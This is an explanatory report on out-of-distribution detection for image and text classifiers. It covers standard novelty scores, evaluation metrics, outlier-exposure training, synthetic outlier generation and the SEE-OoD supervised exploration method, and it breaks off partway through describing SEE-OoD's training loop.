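# Out-of-distribution detection by supervised exploration, and why detectors miss novel inputs

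## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that differ in kind from its training data. Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to one class from a fixed list. A detector runs alongside the classifier, scores each input, and flags it if the score crosses a cut-off. A flagged input can then go to a person or a cautious fallback, and the classifier's answer is not used. Supervised exploration is one way to train a detector, starting from a few real examples of unfamiliar inputs and searching for further kinds so that the detector learns to reject more than those examples. Song, Sun and colleagues (2023) named the approach in *SEE-OoD*.

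A classifier needs a detector because it can only choose from a fixed list of classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. If the classifier knows only pizza, sushi, soup and salad, it will label a selfie as one of those four. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a more serious case, in which a car built for the European market encounters a Chinese traffic sign. Both systems rely on the closed-world assumption, that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data.

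A classifier's confidence often doesn't drop along with its accuracy, which makes its wrong answers more harmful. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the classifier gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, call such confident mistakes "silent failures".

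According to RBC Borealis' *Out-of-distribution II*, a tutorial from an industrial research lab, adding a "none of the above" class works badly in practice because any collection of unfamiliar examples covers only part of what could turn up.

### Features, logits and softmax

A neural classifier reaches its answer in three steps. The network first turns the input $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, the values in its last hidden layer; these are the features. A final linear layer then turns the features into one raw score per class, $f(x) = Wh(x) + b$, and these raw scores are the logits. Last comes the softmax function, which converts the logits into probabilities:

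$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The probabilities of the four dishes are positive and always add up to one, even when the photograph shows a face.

Softmax output depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of (4.6, 0, 0, 0) and (14.6, 10, 10, 10) both give probabilities of roughly (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Softmax discards the overall height of the logits, which some detectors try to recover.

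### Which inputs count as novel

An input is familiar, or in-distribution, if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and novel, or out-of-distribution, if it comes from a different one. Researchers distinguish two kinds of shift. Under semantic shift, new classes appear, as when selfies turn up among photos of dishes; formally, the distribution of labels $P(Y)$ changes. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. Hodge and colleagues define it as a change in the input distribution $p(x)$ while $p(y|x)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays constant. Their example is a vision model trained on images collected by day and deployed at night.

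Most researchers in the field want a detector that flags only semantic shift. A good classifier should still recognize soup in bad light, so *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, treats covariate-shifted inputs of known classes as familiar. But when an input belongs to an unseen class, the model has no correct label available, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) notes. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) likewise defines the task as finding images that belong to none of the known categories, though it adds a harder "full-spectrum" setting in which the system must also handle covariate shift.

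Yang and colleagues call this the mainstream reading but list exceptions. Operators of a medical imaging model may want it to make no prediction for any input that departs from the training data, and a game-playing agent perhaps should not act in any environment other than its own. Song and colleagues also use the wider definition, under which anything outside the training distribution is novel, but the novel inputs in their experiments all belong to new classes. From here on, "novel" means "of a new class" unless otherwise noted.

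Yang and colleagues sorted OOD detection and several neighbouring problems with similar names into one framework. The later survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) starts from that framework. Anomaly detection treats the familiar data as one group, without distinguishing classes. Outlier detection looks for odd items inside a given collection. Open-set recognition is, for classifiers, the same problem as OOD detection, but researchers test it differently. They usually split one dataset by class, while OOD researchers bring in a second dataset.

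Novel inputs are harder to spot when they resemble the familiar ones (near-OOD) than when they do not (far-OOD). *COOkeD* defines near-OOD data as differing from the familiar data only in their classes, and far-OOD data as also differing visibly in style. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead measured the distance between datasets using CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common vector space, and grouped the novel datasets into near, mid and far. Photographs of house numbers were mid for a classifier of CIFAR images (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, among other things) but far for one built on TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs. Whether a dataset counts as near depends on the familiar dataset it is compared with, so the same images can be an easy test for one classifier and a harder one for another.

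### Four standard scores

A score reduces the classifier's response to one number. Papers use different sign conventions, but in all the formulas below, a higher score means a more novel input.

The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline after finding that novel and misclassified inputs tend to receive a lower top probability than correctly classified ones, even though the probability taken alone is a misleading measure of confidence. As a novelty score it is

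$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_i p_i(x)$$

The Wasserstein score in SEE-OoD reduces to this same quantity when confusing any two classes costs the same.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, went back to the logits. Their energy score, at its default setting, is

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$$

High logits give low energy. The two sets of logits above have the same softmax probabilities, but their energies are about −4.6 and −14.6. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a familiar photograph and a novel one have top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. They also show that the logarithm of the MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have a low energy and a high largest logit, so the two terms partly offset each other and the MSP loses some of the signal.

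The Mahalanobis distance works on the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share, and score an input by its distance to the closest class:

$$S_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x) = \min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

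The inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around the class mean.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on a classifier's features and found that it failed. Their own score does without it. They scale every feature vector to length one, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and measure how far the input lies from its $k$-th nearest training example:

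$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

They used $k = 50$ for the ten-class CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for the hundred-class CIFAR-100.

In these basic forms, all four scores work with an already trained classifier and need no novel examples. Other methods change the training. Outlier exposure, for example, trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers.

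### Setting the threshold

A score becomes a detector once someone picks a threshold. The usual rule uses only familiar inputs and sets the threshold so that 95% of them pass. Sun and colleagues stress that this is convenient because nobody has to guess in advance what novel inputs will look like. About 5% of familiar inputs will set off a false alarm, as long as they keep resembling the ones used to set the threshold. The share of novel inputs the detector catches has to be found by testing.

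If the rule sets the threshold for the food classifier's MSP score at 0.40, the detector flags any photograph whose top probability is below 0.60. A pizza that receives (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) scores 0.03 and passes. A selfie that receives (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) scores 0.75, the highest possible score with four classes, and is flagged. A second selfie receives (0.96, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01) and scores 0.04, so it passes and the user reads "pizza, 96%". Lowering the threshold below 0.04 would catch the second selfie, but the detector would then also flag every real dish with a top probability under 0.96.

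### Detection rate, FPR95 and AUROC

The most direct measure of a detector is its detection rate at 95%, the share of novel inputs it flags when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs through. Many papers report the complement, FPR95, the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines it as the proportion of novel inputs that the detector mistakes for familiar ones, so lower is better. An FPR95 of 30% is the same result as a detection rate of 70%.

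Papers differ on which inputs they call positive. The definition above treats familiar inputs as positive, as do Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues. Song and colleagues call novel inputs positive and report a "true positive rate at 95% true negative rate". Lee and colleagues call novel inputs negative, so they report the same quantity, the detection rate at 95%, as a "true negative rate at 95% true positive rate".

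Other papers compute FPR95 differently. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) traces two versions through the literature. In the first, the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that also pass. In the second, the threshold is set so that the detector catches 95% of novel inputs, and FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags. Papers that cite one another switch between the two without explanation, and *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) notes that some never state which class they count as positive. From here on, this report treats novel inputs as the positive class, and FPR95 always means 100% minus the detection rate at 95%.

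AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of novel inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on Wall Street Journal text and measured an AUROC of 0.80 against tweets but only 0.61 against blog posts, whose style is closer to newswire.

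Swapping the positive class leaves AUROC unchanged, because the comparison within each pair stays the same. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), often reported alongside AUROC, depends on which class is positive. For the blog posts, the same scores gave an AUPR of 0.88 with the familiar text as the positive class and 0.30 with the novel text.

Detection rate and AUROC can rank detectors differently. Sun and colleagues compared the four scores on a single CIFAR-10 classifier with 94% accuracy, against five sets of novel images. These are the averages, with their FPR95 figures converted into detection rates:

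| Score | Computed from | Detection rate at 95% | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | softmax probabilities | 42.3% | 0.909 |
| Energy | logits | 62.0% | 0.931 |
| Mahalanobis distance | features | 62.1% | 0.865 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | features | 70.9% | 0.946 |

The Mahalanobis distance has about the same average detection rate as energy and a much higher one than the MSP, but it has the lowest AUROC. Its detection rate also varies widely between sets of novel images. It detected 91% of the house-number photographs but under 17% of the scenes in Places365. Results also depend on the set-up. Liu and colleagues used another network and six sets of novel images, and measured detection rates of 49% for the MSP and 67% for energy.

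### When novel inputs are rare

Neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate depends on how common novel inputs are, which makes results easier to compare but also easier to misread. Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and it receives 10,000 inputs, 1% of which are novel. It catches 80 of the 100 novel inputs but also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Of its 575 alarms, only about 14% are correct.

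If 10% of the inputs were novel, the same detector would raise 1,250 alarms, and 800 of them (64%) would be correct. A lower false-alarm rate helps when novel inputs are rare, which is one reason to look at results with 99% of familiar inputs let through, as Song and colleagues also do. Moving the threshold that way lowers the detection rate or, at best, leaves it unchanged.

Accuracy is an even worse guide. The detector in the example sorts 9,485 of the 10,000 inputs correctly, or just under 95%, while a detector that never flags anything reaches 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel chose AUROC over accuracy for this reason.

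### Novelty detection and failure prediction

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from outside the training distribution, while failure prediction ranks the classifier's answers by how likely they are to be wrong, whether or not the input is novel. A soup that the classifier labels as salad is a failure on a familiar input, so a good novelty detector should not flag it. An unknown unknown is an input, novel or familiar, on which the model is confident but wrong.

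Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting misclassified familiar inputs and detecting novel inputs as separate problems, although they used the MSP for both. The best score for one is often not the best for the other. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's comparison, simple probability-based scores did best at finding misclassified familiar images. For novel images, the leading scores depended on the type of network. In convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes led on near-OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images grew more distant.

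## Training a detector on collected or synthetic outliers

Unlike the four standard scores, training on outliers changes the classifier, so that its response to novel inputs is easier to tell apart from its response to familiar ones. The outliers can be real examples that were collected or synthetic ones generated by a program. Supervised exploration combines the two, as in SEE-OoD, where a few real outliers guide the generation of synthetic ones.

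### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed a simple way to use collected outliers. They take a large, varied collection of images that belong to none of the known classes and train the classifier to be unsure about them. With $K$ classes, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_i(x')\Big]$$

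The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which falls as the correct class $y$ gains probability. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction, which is lowest when every class receives $1/K$. Suppose a selfie is one of the outliers used to train the food classifier. The second term is 1.39 for a prediction of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), the minimum for four classes, and 3.46 for (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, low enough that classification accuracy hardly changed.

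For CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. For text classifiers, they used sentences from Wikipedia. Ten more passes over the data were enough for most of the image classifiers. The training and test outliers came from separate datasets, and the researchers did not tune the method to the test sets. They use the version of FPR95 that counts false alarms, so AUROC is the better figure to compare. With the MSP as the score, average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10, from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100 and from 0.649 to 0.922 for Tiny ImageNet. For a classifier of film-review sentiment, it rose from 0.616 to 0.893.

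Training on one kind of outlier sometimes helped a classifier detect very different kinds. A classifier of house numbers trained with only natural photographs as outliers could also detect emojis and letters from street signs. But when the researchers made outliers by distorting images with noise, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other outliers.

### Energy fine-tuning

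Outlier exposure acts on the probabilities, which discard the overall height of the logits. Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to the energy. They keep the classification loss and add a term with two margins, $m_{\text{in}}$ for familiar inputs and a higher one, $m_{\text{out}}$, for outliers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\max(0,\, S_{\text{energy}}(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - S_{\text{energy}}(x'))^2\big]$$

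With margins of −23 and −5, for example, a familiar image adds nothing to the loss once its energy is below −23, and an outlier adds nothing once its energy is above −5. Training pushes both groups out of the gap between the margins. (The candidate values printed in the paper seem to have the two margins swapped, since a familiar margin above the outlier margin would create no gap.) The researchers also tried a single margin on the difference between the two energies. The difference settled, but the energies themselves kept drifting, and training was less stable.

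On CIFAR-10, with the same auxiliary outliers and six test sets, the average detection rate at 95% was 91.5% for outlier exposure and 96.7% for energy fine-tuning. Both are large improvements on the 67% that the energy score reached without any outliers. Energy fine-tuning's largest gain over outlier exposure was on the scenes of Places365, from 80.9% to 91.0%. On CIFAR-100, its average gain was about 10.6 points. All these gains depend on training with a very broad collection of photographs.

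### WOOD, and why its score equals 1 minus the MSP

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *WOOD*, start from a different measure, the Wasserstein distance. It treats two probability distributions as two ways of heaping up the same amount of earth and gives the lowest cost of turning one heap into the other. WOOD measures the distance from the classifier's prediction $p$ to each fully confident prediction $y^k$, which puts probability 1 on class $k$ and 0 on all others, and takes the smallest:

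$$S_{\text{WOOD}}(x) = \min_k \min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} M_{ij}, \qquad \text{where } \sum_j P_{ij} = y^k_i \ \text{ and } \ \sum_i P_{ij} = p_j$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the amount of probability moved between classes $i$ and $j$, and $M_{ij}$ is the cost of moving one unit. With equal costs, $M_{ij}$ is 1 between different classes and 0 from a class to itself. The formula then simplifies in four steps.

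1. Since $y^k_i = 0$ for every class except $k$, every row of $P$ other than row $k$ sums to zero. No entry can be negative, so those rows contain only zeros.
2. Row $k$ must then supply each column by itself, which forces $P_{kj} = p_j$. Only one plan satisfies the constraints, so there is nothing left to optimise.
3. The cost of that plan is $\sum_j p_j M_{kj}$. With equal costs, the probability already on class $k$ moves for free and the rest costs 1 per unit, which gives $1 - p_k$.
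4. The smallest value over all $k$ belongs to the class with the highest probability, so $S_{\text{WOOD}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x) = S_{\text{MSP}}(x)$.

For any given classifier, the two scores rank all inputs identically. Wang and colleagues derive the single feasible plan, but they apply it to a second cost matrix, which changes with the prediction and gives a score of $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. For equal costs, they estimate that computing time grows with the cube of the number of classes, but by the derivation above, finding the largest probability is enough.

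So WOOD's contribution is its training loss, which is the classification loss minus $\beta$ times the average score of the outliers, with $\beta = 0.1$. With equal costs, minimising it pushes down the top probability on outliers. Outlier exposure also has its optimum at the uniform prediction, but WOOD's gradient is much weaker on the outliers about which the classifier is most confident. For the selfie with a pizza probability of 0.97, leaving aside $\lambda$ and $\beta$, the slope of the outlier exposure term with respect to the pizza logit is $0.97 - 0.25 = 0.72$, while the slope of the top probability is $0.97 \times 0.03 \approx 0.03$.

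It still worked well in Wang and colleagues' experiments. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the outliers, the detection rate was 99.95%, against 84% for ODIN, a refinement of the MSP, and 81% for the Mahalanobis distance. However, each experiment paired a familiar dataset with one outlier dataset, and none tested the classifier on a third kind of image.

### Overfitting to the outliers at hand

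A third kind of image can undo the result. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, an earlier paper by the group behind the Mahalanobis score, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the only outliers. Their loss is the outlier exposure loss up to a constant. They then measured the detection rate at 95% on the house numbers and on three kinds of image that the classifier had never seen:

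| Novel test images | Trained without outliers | Trained against house numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers (seen in training) | 13.7% | 99.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% |
| LSUN scenes | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Random noise | 2.8% | 3.3% |

The classifier learned to reject house numbers almost perfectly and became slightly worse at rejecting other photographs. (The first column is low even for the MSP; this was an older network with an accuracy of about 80%.)

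This happens because the outlier term in the loss is an average over the outliers in the training set, so it constrains the model only on those images. Two food classifiers that give identical predictions for every dish and selfie in the training data would have the same loss, even if one were unsure about all other photographs and the other labelled a shoe "pizza" with 96% confidence. Training could produce either one, depending on how the network generalises. If the network can recognise the training outliers by a simple cue, such as a face or a noise pattern, it can reduce the loss without learning anything broader.

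Swapping the two datasets gave a very different result. A house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 images as outliers detected essentially all the images in the three unseen sets. More varied outliers help. Photographs of animals and vehicles are varied, and digits are a narrow class to separate from other images, whereas a classifier of photographs learns very little about other photographs from digits.

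Lee and colleagues thought the position of the outliers might matter more than their number. They tested this with two clusters of points on a plane 100 units wide. When they scattered 100 outliers over the whole plane, the classifier stayed overconfident in areas around the clusters. When they drew the same number from a square 40 units wide that surrounded the clusters, the classifier was confident only near the data. They concluded that outliers at the edge of the familiar data could be enough, since low confidence there might spread to everything beyond.

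### Generating samples at the edge of the data

Real examples from the edge are hard to find, so Lee and colleagues generated them with a modified generative adversarial network (GAN). An ordinary GAN consists of a generator $G$, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator $D$, which learns to tell those images from real ones. As the two train against each other, the generator's images come to resemble the training data. The modified version adds a term that involves the classifier:

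$$\min_G \max_D\ \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, p(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\big[\log(1 - D(x))\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the classifier's prediction is from the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$, so the first term favours images that the classifier labels with low confidence. The other two terms are those of the ordinary GAN and keep the images close to the training data. Together, the three terms should lead the generator to produce images at the border of the training data, which closely resemble it but fit no class. Training alternates between updating the generator to produce samples for the current classifier and updating the classifier to be less confident on them.

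The detection rate for LSUN scenes rose from 14.0% to 39.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.3% to 98.9% on house numbers. On CIFAR-10, the generated samples worked better as training outliers than real house numbers did, but the detector still missed more than 60% of the scenes. The method also still needed some real outliers, because the researchers used 1,000 images from each novel dataset to tune settings such as $\beta$ and the learning rate. Hendrycks and colleagues later found that real and varied outliers worked better than this generator's samples.

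Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) offer one explanation in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*. They repeated the joint training on a simple three-dimensional problem, with two classes on opposite parts of the surface of a sphere. Even after much tuning, the generator placed its samples close to the data but left parts of the boundary uncovered. The objective doesn't require full coverage, so a generator can satisfy every term by placing all its samples along one stretch of the boundary.

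This problem did not show up in the original toy experiment because Lee and colleagues started with a classifier they had already trained on outliers near the boundary. The generator only had to find where that classifier's predictions were uncertain, and those places already lay along the boundary.

Vernekar and colleagues proposed generating outliers from the training images instead, so that the outliers would be as spread out as the data. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it, and used it to estimate the surface on which the familiar images lie. Some of their outliers are training images moved off this surface at a right angle, while others lie on the surface in its sparse outer regions. The classifier then learns all of them as one additional class.

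With clothing images as the familiar data and handwritten digits as the novel data, this method detected 95.9% of the digits, compared with 12.6% for the adversarial generator. The advantage disappeared when the familiar and novel images were both digits and so more alike. A classifier of the digits 0 to 4 detected 77.0% of the digits 5 to 9 with the new outliers, 78.1% with the adversarial ones and 81.8% with plain MSP and no outliers. The corresponding split of the clothing data showed a clear gain, so generated outliers can help detect new classes of the same kind, but not reliably. All these images were small and grey, yet each still had 776 off-surface directions, far too many to sample thoroughly.

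### Synthetic features: from VOS to geometric constraints

A classifier's features have far fewer dimensions than its input images and are easier to sample. In 2022 Du and colleagues introduced Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), which fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and draws outliers from its low-density tails. These outliers are feature vectors with no corresponding images. The classifier's final layer turns each one into logits, from which the method computes an energy. A small learned function then converts the energy into a probability that the input is familiar, and training raises this probability for real features and lowers it for synthetic ones.

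Unlike the adversarial generator, VOS covers the surroundings of every class by design. But it assumes that the features are Gaussian, an assumption that failed Sun and colleagues' test. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) object in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* that real features form elongated and irregular shapes, so samples from a fitted Gaussian may overlap with familiar data or land in places that don't matter.

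Their own method, GCOS, chooses a direction first and a distance afterwards. For each class it finds the directions in which the training features vary most, keeps as many as are needed to explain about 90% of the variance, and sets these aside. What remains are directions in which the class hardly varies. Features of golden retrievers may differ a lot with pose and lighting, but a vector that departs from the class mean $\mu$ along one of the quiet directions $v$ resembles no golden retriever in the training set. The synthetic outlier is

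$$z = \mu + \alpha v$$

GCOS sets $\alpha$ so that the outlier's Mahalanobis distance falls between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the distances for held-out familiar images. A nearer point would be impossible to separate from familiar data, and the classifier would learn nothing from a farther one because it would be too easy. During training, a margin loss pushes apart the energy scores of the synthetic and familiar features.

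Karzanov and Detyniecki tested GCOS on four problems in which the novel images come from the same domain as the familiar ones. They compared it with VOS and with NCIS, a method from 2024 that generates whole outlier images with a diffusion model at a much higher computing cost. These are the detection rates at 95%, converted from their FPR95 figures:

| Task | No outliers | VOS | NCIS | GCOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
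| Digits in the wrong colour | 67.5% | 81.5% | 75.5% | 99.0% |
| Unseen dog breeds | 20.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Defective industrial objects | 72.3% | 29.2% | 96.9% | 76.9% |
| Other eye diseases | 18.5% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 27.0% |

GCOS had the highest average AUROC, 0.935 against 0.920 for NCIS and 0.862 for VOS. On the industrial objects, VOS did far worse than using no outliers, which fits the objection that badly placed outliers can do harm. Two of the tasks don't test for new classes in the sense used here, since changing a digit's colour or scratching an object doesn't change its class.

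The most worrying result involves eye diseases. With a classifier trained on five grades of diabetic retinopathy, GCOS failed to flag 73% of the images that showed glaucoma and other conditions. The method assumes that novel inputs differ from the familiar data along directions in which the familiar classes hardly vary. If a new disease changes the features in much the same directions as worsening retinopathy does, training on outliers along the low-variance directions won't help the classifier detect it. This may explain the missed images, though the experiment can't confirm it.

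### Outlier images made from the training data

Outliers synthesized in feature space lack any information that the features leave out. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, CVPR 2026) works on the images instead, to address classifiers' reliance on backgrounds. In the Waterbirds dataset, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A classifier can do well by using the background, and it may then confidently label a picture of an empty lake as a water bird. An outlier meant to correct this should show the lake without the bird.

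Regmi makes such images with the gradient of the true class's logit, which shows how strongly each pixel affects that logit:

$$x' = x + \alpha \frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial x}$$

A large $\alpha$ destroys the pixels that matter most for the class, presumably those of the bird, and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. Because the change follows the gradient upwards, it also tends to raise the logit of the true class. The image then has no recognisable bird, but the classifier still tends to classify it as a water bird. Training pushes the classifier's prediction for this image towards uniform, as in outlier exposure. The method also rescales every feature vector to a fixed length, so the network can't gain confidence just by producing longer vectors.

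Regmi compared the method with more than 30 others. The paper describes FPR95 in terms of false alarms on familiar images, so the table gives AUROC instead. The Waterbirds and CelebA rows use novel images with familiar backgrounds or surroundings, the aircraft and car rows use aircraft and car models not seen in training, and the CIFAR rows use the usual unrelated datasets.

| Familiar dataset | MSP, no outliers | VOS | Outlier exposure | Regmi's method |
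| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 0.772 | 0.787 | 0.926 | 0.975 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.825 | 0.826 | 0.702 | 0.865 |
| Aircraft | 0.805 | 0.854 | 0.829 | 0.898 |
| Cars | 0.871 | 0.864 | 0.856 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.785 | 0.814 | 0.868 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.911 | 0.920 | 0.928 | 0.983 |

Real outliers from an unrelated collection made detection worse on faces and cars. The direction of the gradient strongly affected detection. On cars, subtracting the gradient gave an AUROC of only 0.863, and shuffling the important pixels gave 0.854. In both cases, the damaged object probably no longer triggers the true class, so the classifier has less to unlearn. Accuracy on familiar images stayed within about a point of the baseline or improved.

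The method needs no external data, but it relies on the model's gradients to identify which pixels matter. These gradients are a poor guide early in training, and Regmi acknowledges that the first outliers it produces may not be outliers. A model that relies heavily on the lake would also have large gradients there, so the method would destroy the background it is meant to preserve. The method is best suited to detecting novel inputs that look like familiar scenes with the object replaced or altered.

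### Synthetic outliers in street scenes

In driving, a novel object usually appears among familiar ones, so the system has to find it as well as recognise that it is novel. Object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object in an image, learn to treat everything outside their class list as background. A detector may therefore draw no box around a sofa on the road, and a novelty score computed only for boxes would then miss it.

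In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the object detector to draw boxes around outliers too. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got 90 kinds, including animals and household items. They then used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to add these objects to real street photographs, either in place of a familiar object or on a free stretch of road. A second model checked the results, because the generator sometimes produced the wrong object, such as another car instead of a penguin. The training set had 10,702 images with 15,604 synthetic outliers, all labelled as one extra class.

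On a test set of real obstacles on roads, the new object detector found 474 of 557, or 85%, and drew 471 false boxes. The same type of detector trained without outliers found 142. VOS, retrained on the same street scenes, found 16. Its synthetic features train a detector to classify boxes but not to place them. Training the new detector with outliers lowered its average precision (a combined measure of missed objects and false boxes, on a scale of 100) on familiar objects by about two points.

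Twenty of the 90 kinds of object also occur in the test sets, so the detector might have learned to recognize those particular objects. To check, Ilyas and colleagues retrained it without those 20 kinds, and separately without 20 kinds that occur in no test set. With one of their models, average precision on a set of lost cargo and other small obstacles fell from 29.2 to 25.6 without the overlapping kinds and to 25.1 without the others. The loss seems to come from having less variety, rather than from which objects are missing. With another model both losses were small, though removing the overlapping kinds lowered the score by about a point more.

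The training images still cover a fairly narrow range of novel objects. Each is a distinct object that a language model would be likely to list, placed where the generator can paint it, with at most three in an image. The new detector performed much worse on web photographs with unusual viewpoints and crowded groups of objects, such as a flock of sheep. It found 57% of the novel objects in these photographs, slightly fewer than the 61% found by the version trained without outliers, although it drew less than a fifth as many false boxes.

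## How supervised exploration works: the SEE-OoD method

SEE-OoD trains a classifier on a handful of real outliers and, at the same time, uses the classifier's scores to guide a generator that produces more. Song and colleagues designed it to avoid both the overfitting that comes from training only on collected outliers and the poor placement of outliers generated only from the familiar data.

SEE-OoD requires a few genuine outliers at the start, which is realistic in many applications. In the paper's example, the developers of a face-recognition system know in advance that a picture without a face is an outlier. Supplying outliers is harder in a factory, where a classifier of known defects may encounter a new defect that looks much like the old ones and that nobody has photographed yet.

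### Two networks, one objective

Like a GAN, SEE-OoD has a generator ($G$) and a discriminator ($D$), but the discriminator is the classifier itself. It outputs a probability for each of the $K$ familiar classes and has no separate output for "novel" or "generated".

SEE-OoD measures novelty only with the Wasserstein score, which it takes from Wang and colleagues. With equal costs, the score is again $S(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$, which is at most $1 - 1/K$. Song and colleagues suggest that engineers could choose unequal costs, for instance by assigning a lower cost to confusing two similar road signs than two very different ones, but all their experiments use equal costs.

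The generator turns a vector $z$ of random numbers into an artificial input, such as an image. Both networks train on the same objective:

$$\min_D \max_G\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;-\; \beta_{\text{OoD}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[S(x')\big] \;+\; \beta_z\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[S(G(z))\big]$$

The first two terms are the WOOD loss, and the third is the average score of the generated samples. Training adjusts the classifier to make the total smaller and the generator to make it larger. Since the generator appears only in the third term, it can increase the total only by producing samples with higher scores.

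Take the food classifier again, with the weights that the researchers used for images, $\beta_{\text{OoD}} = 0.1$ and $\beta_z = 0.001$. Suppose it gives a real pizza a probability of 0.97, a selfie from the outlier set a uniform prediction, and a generated image the prediction (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10). The scores of the selfie and the generated image are 0.75 and 0.60, and the total is

$$-\log 0.97 - 0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.001 \times 0.60 \approx -0.044$$

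A generator update changes the generated image so that its score moves from 0.60 towards 0.75. A classifier update makes the prediction for the pizza more confident and keeps the prediction for the selfie uniform. Oddly for a detector, it also lowers the generated image's score, making the classifier more confident about that image.

### The training loop

Training alternates between the two networks. One round of the algorithm goes as follows.

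1. Draw a batch of labelled familiar images, a batch of real outliers and a batch of random vectors, and have the generator turn the vectors into images.
2. Compute the three-term loss on these batches and move the classifier's parameters one step downhill. Repeat both steps $n_d$ times, with new batches each time.
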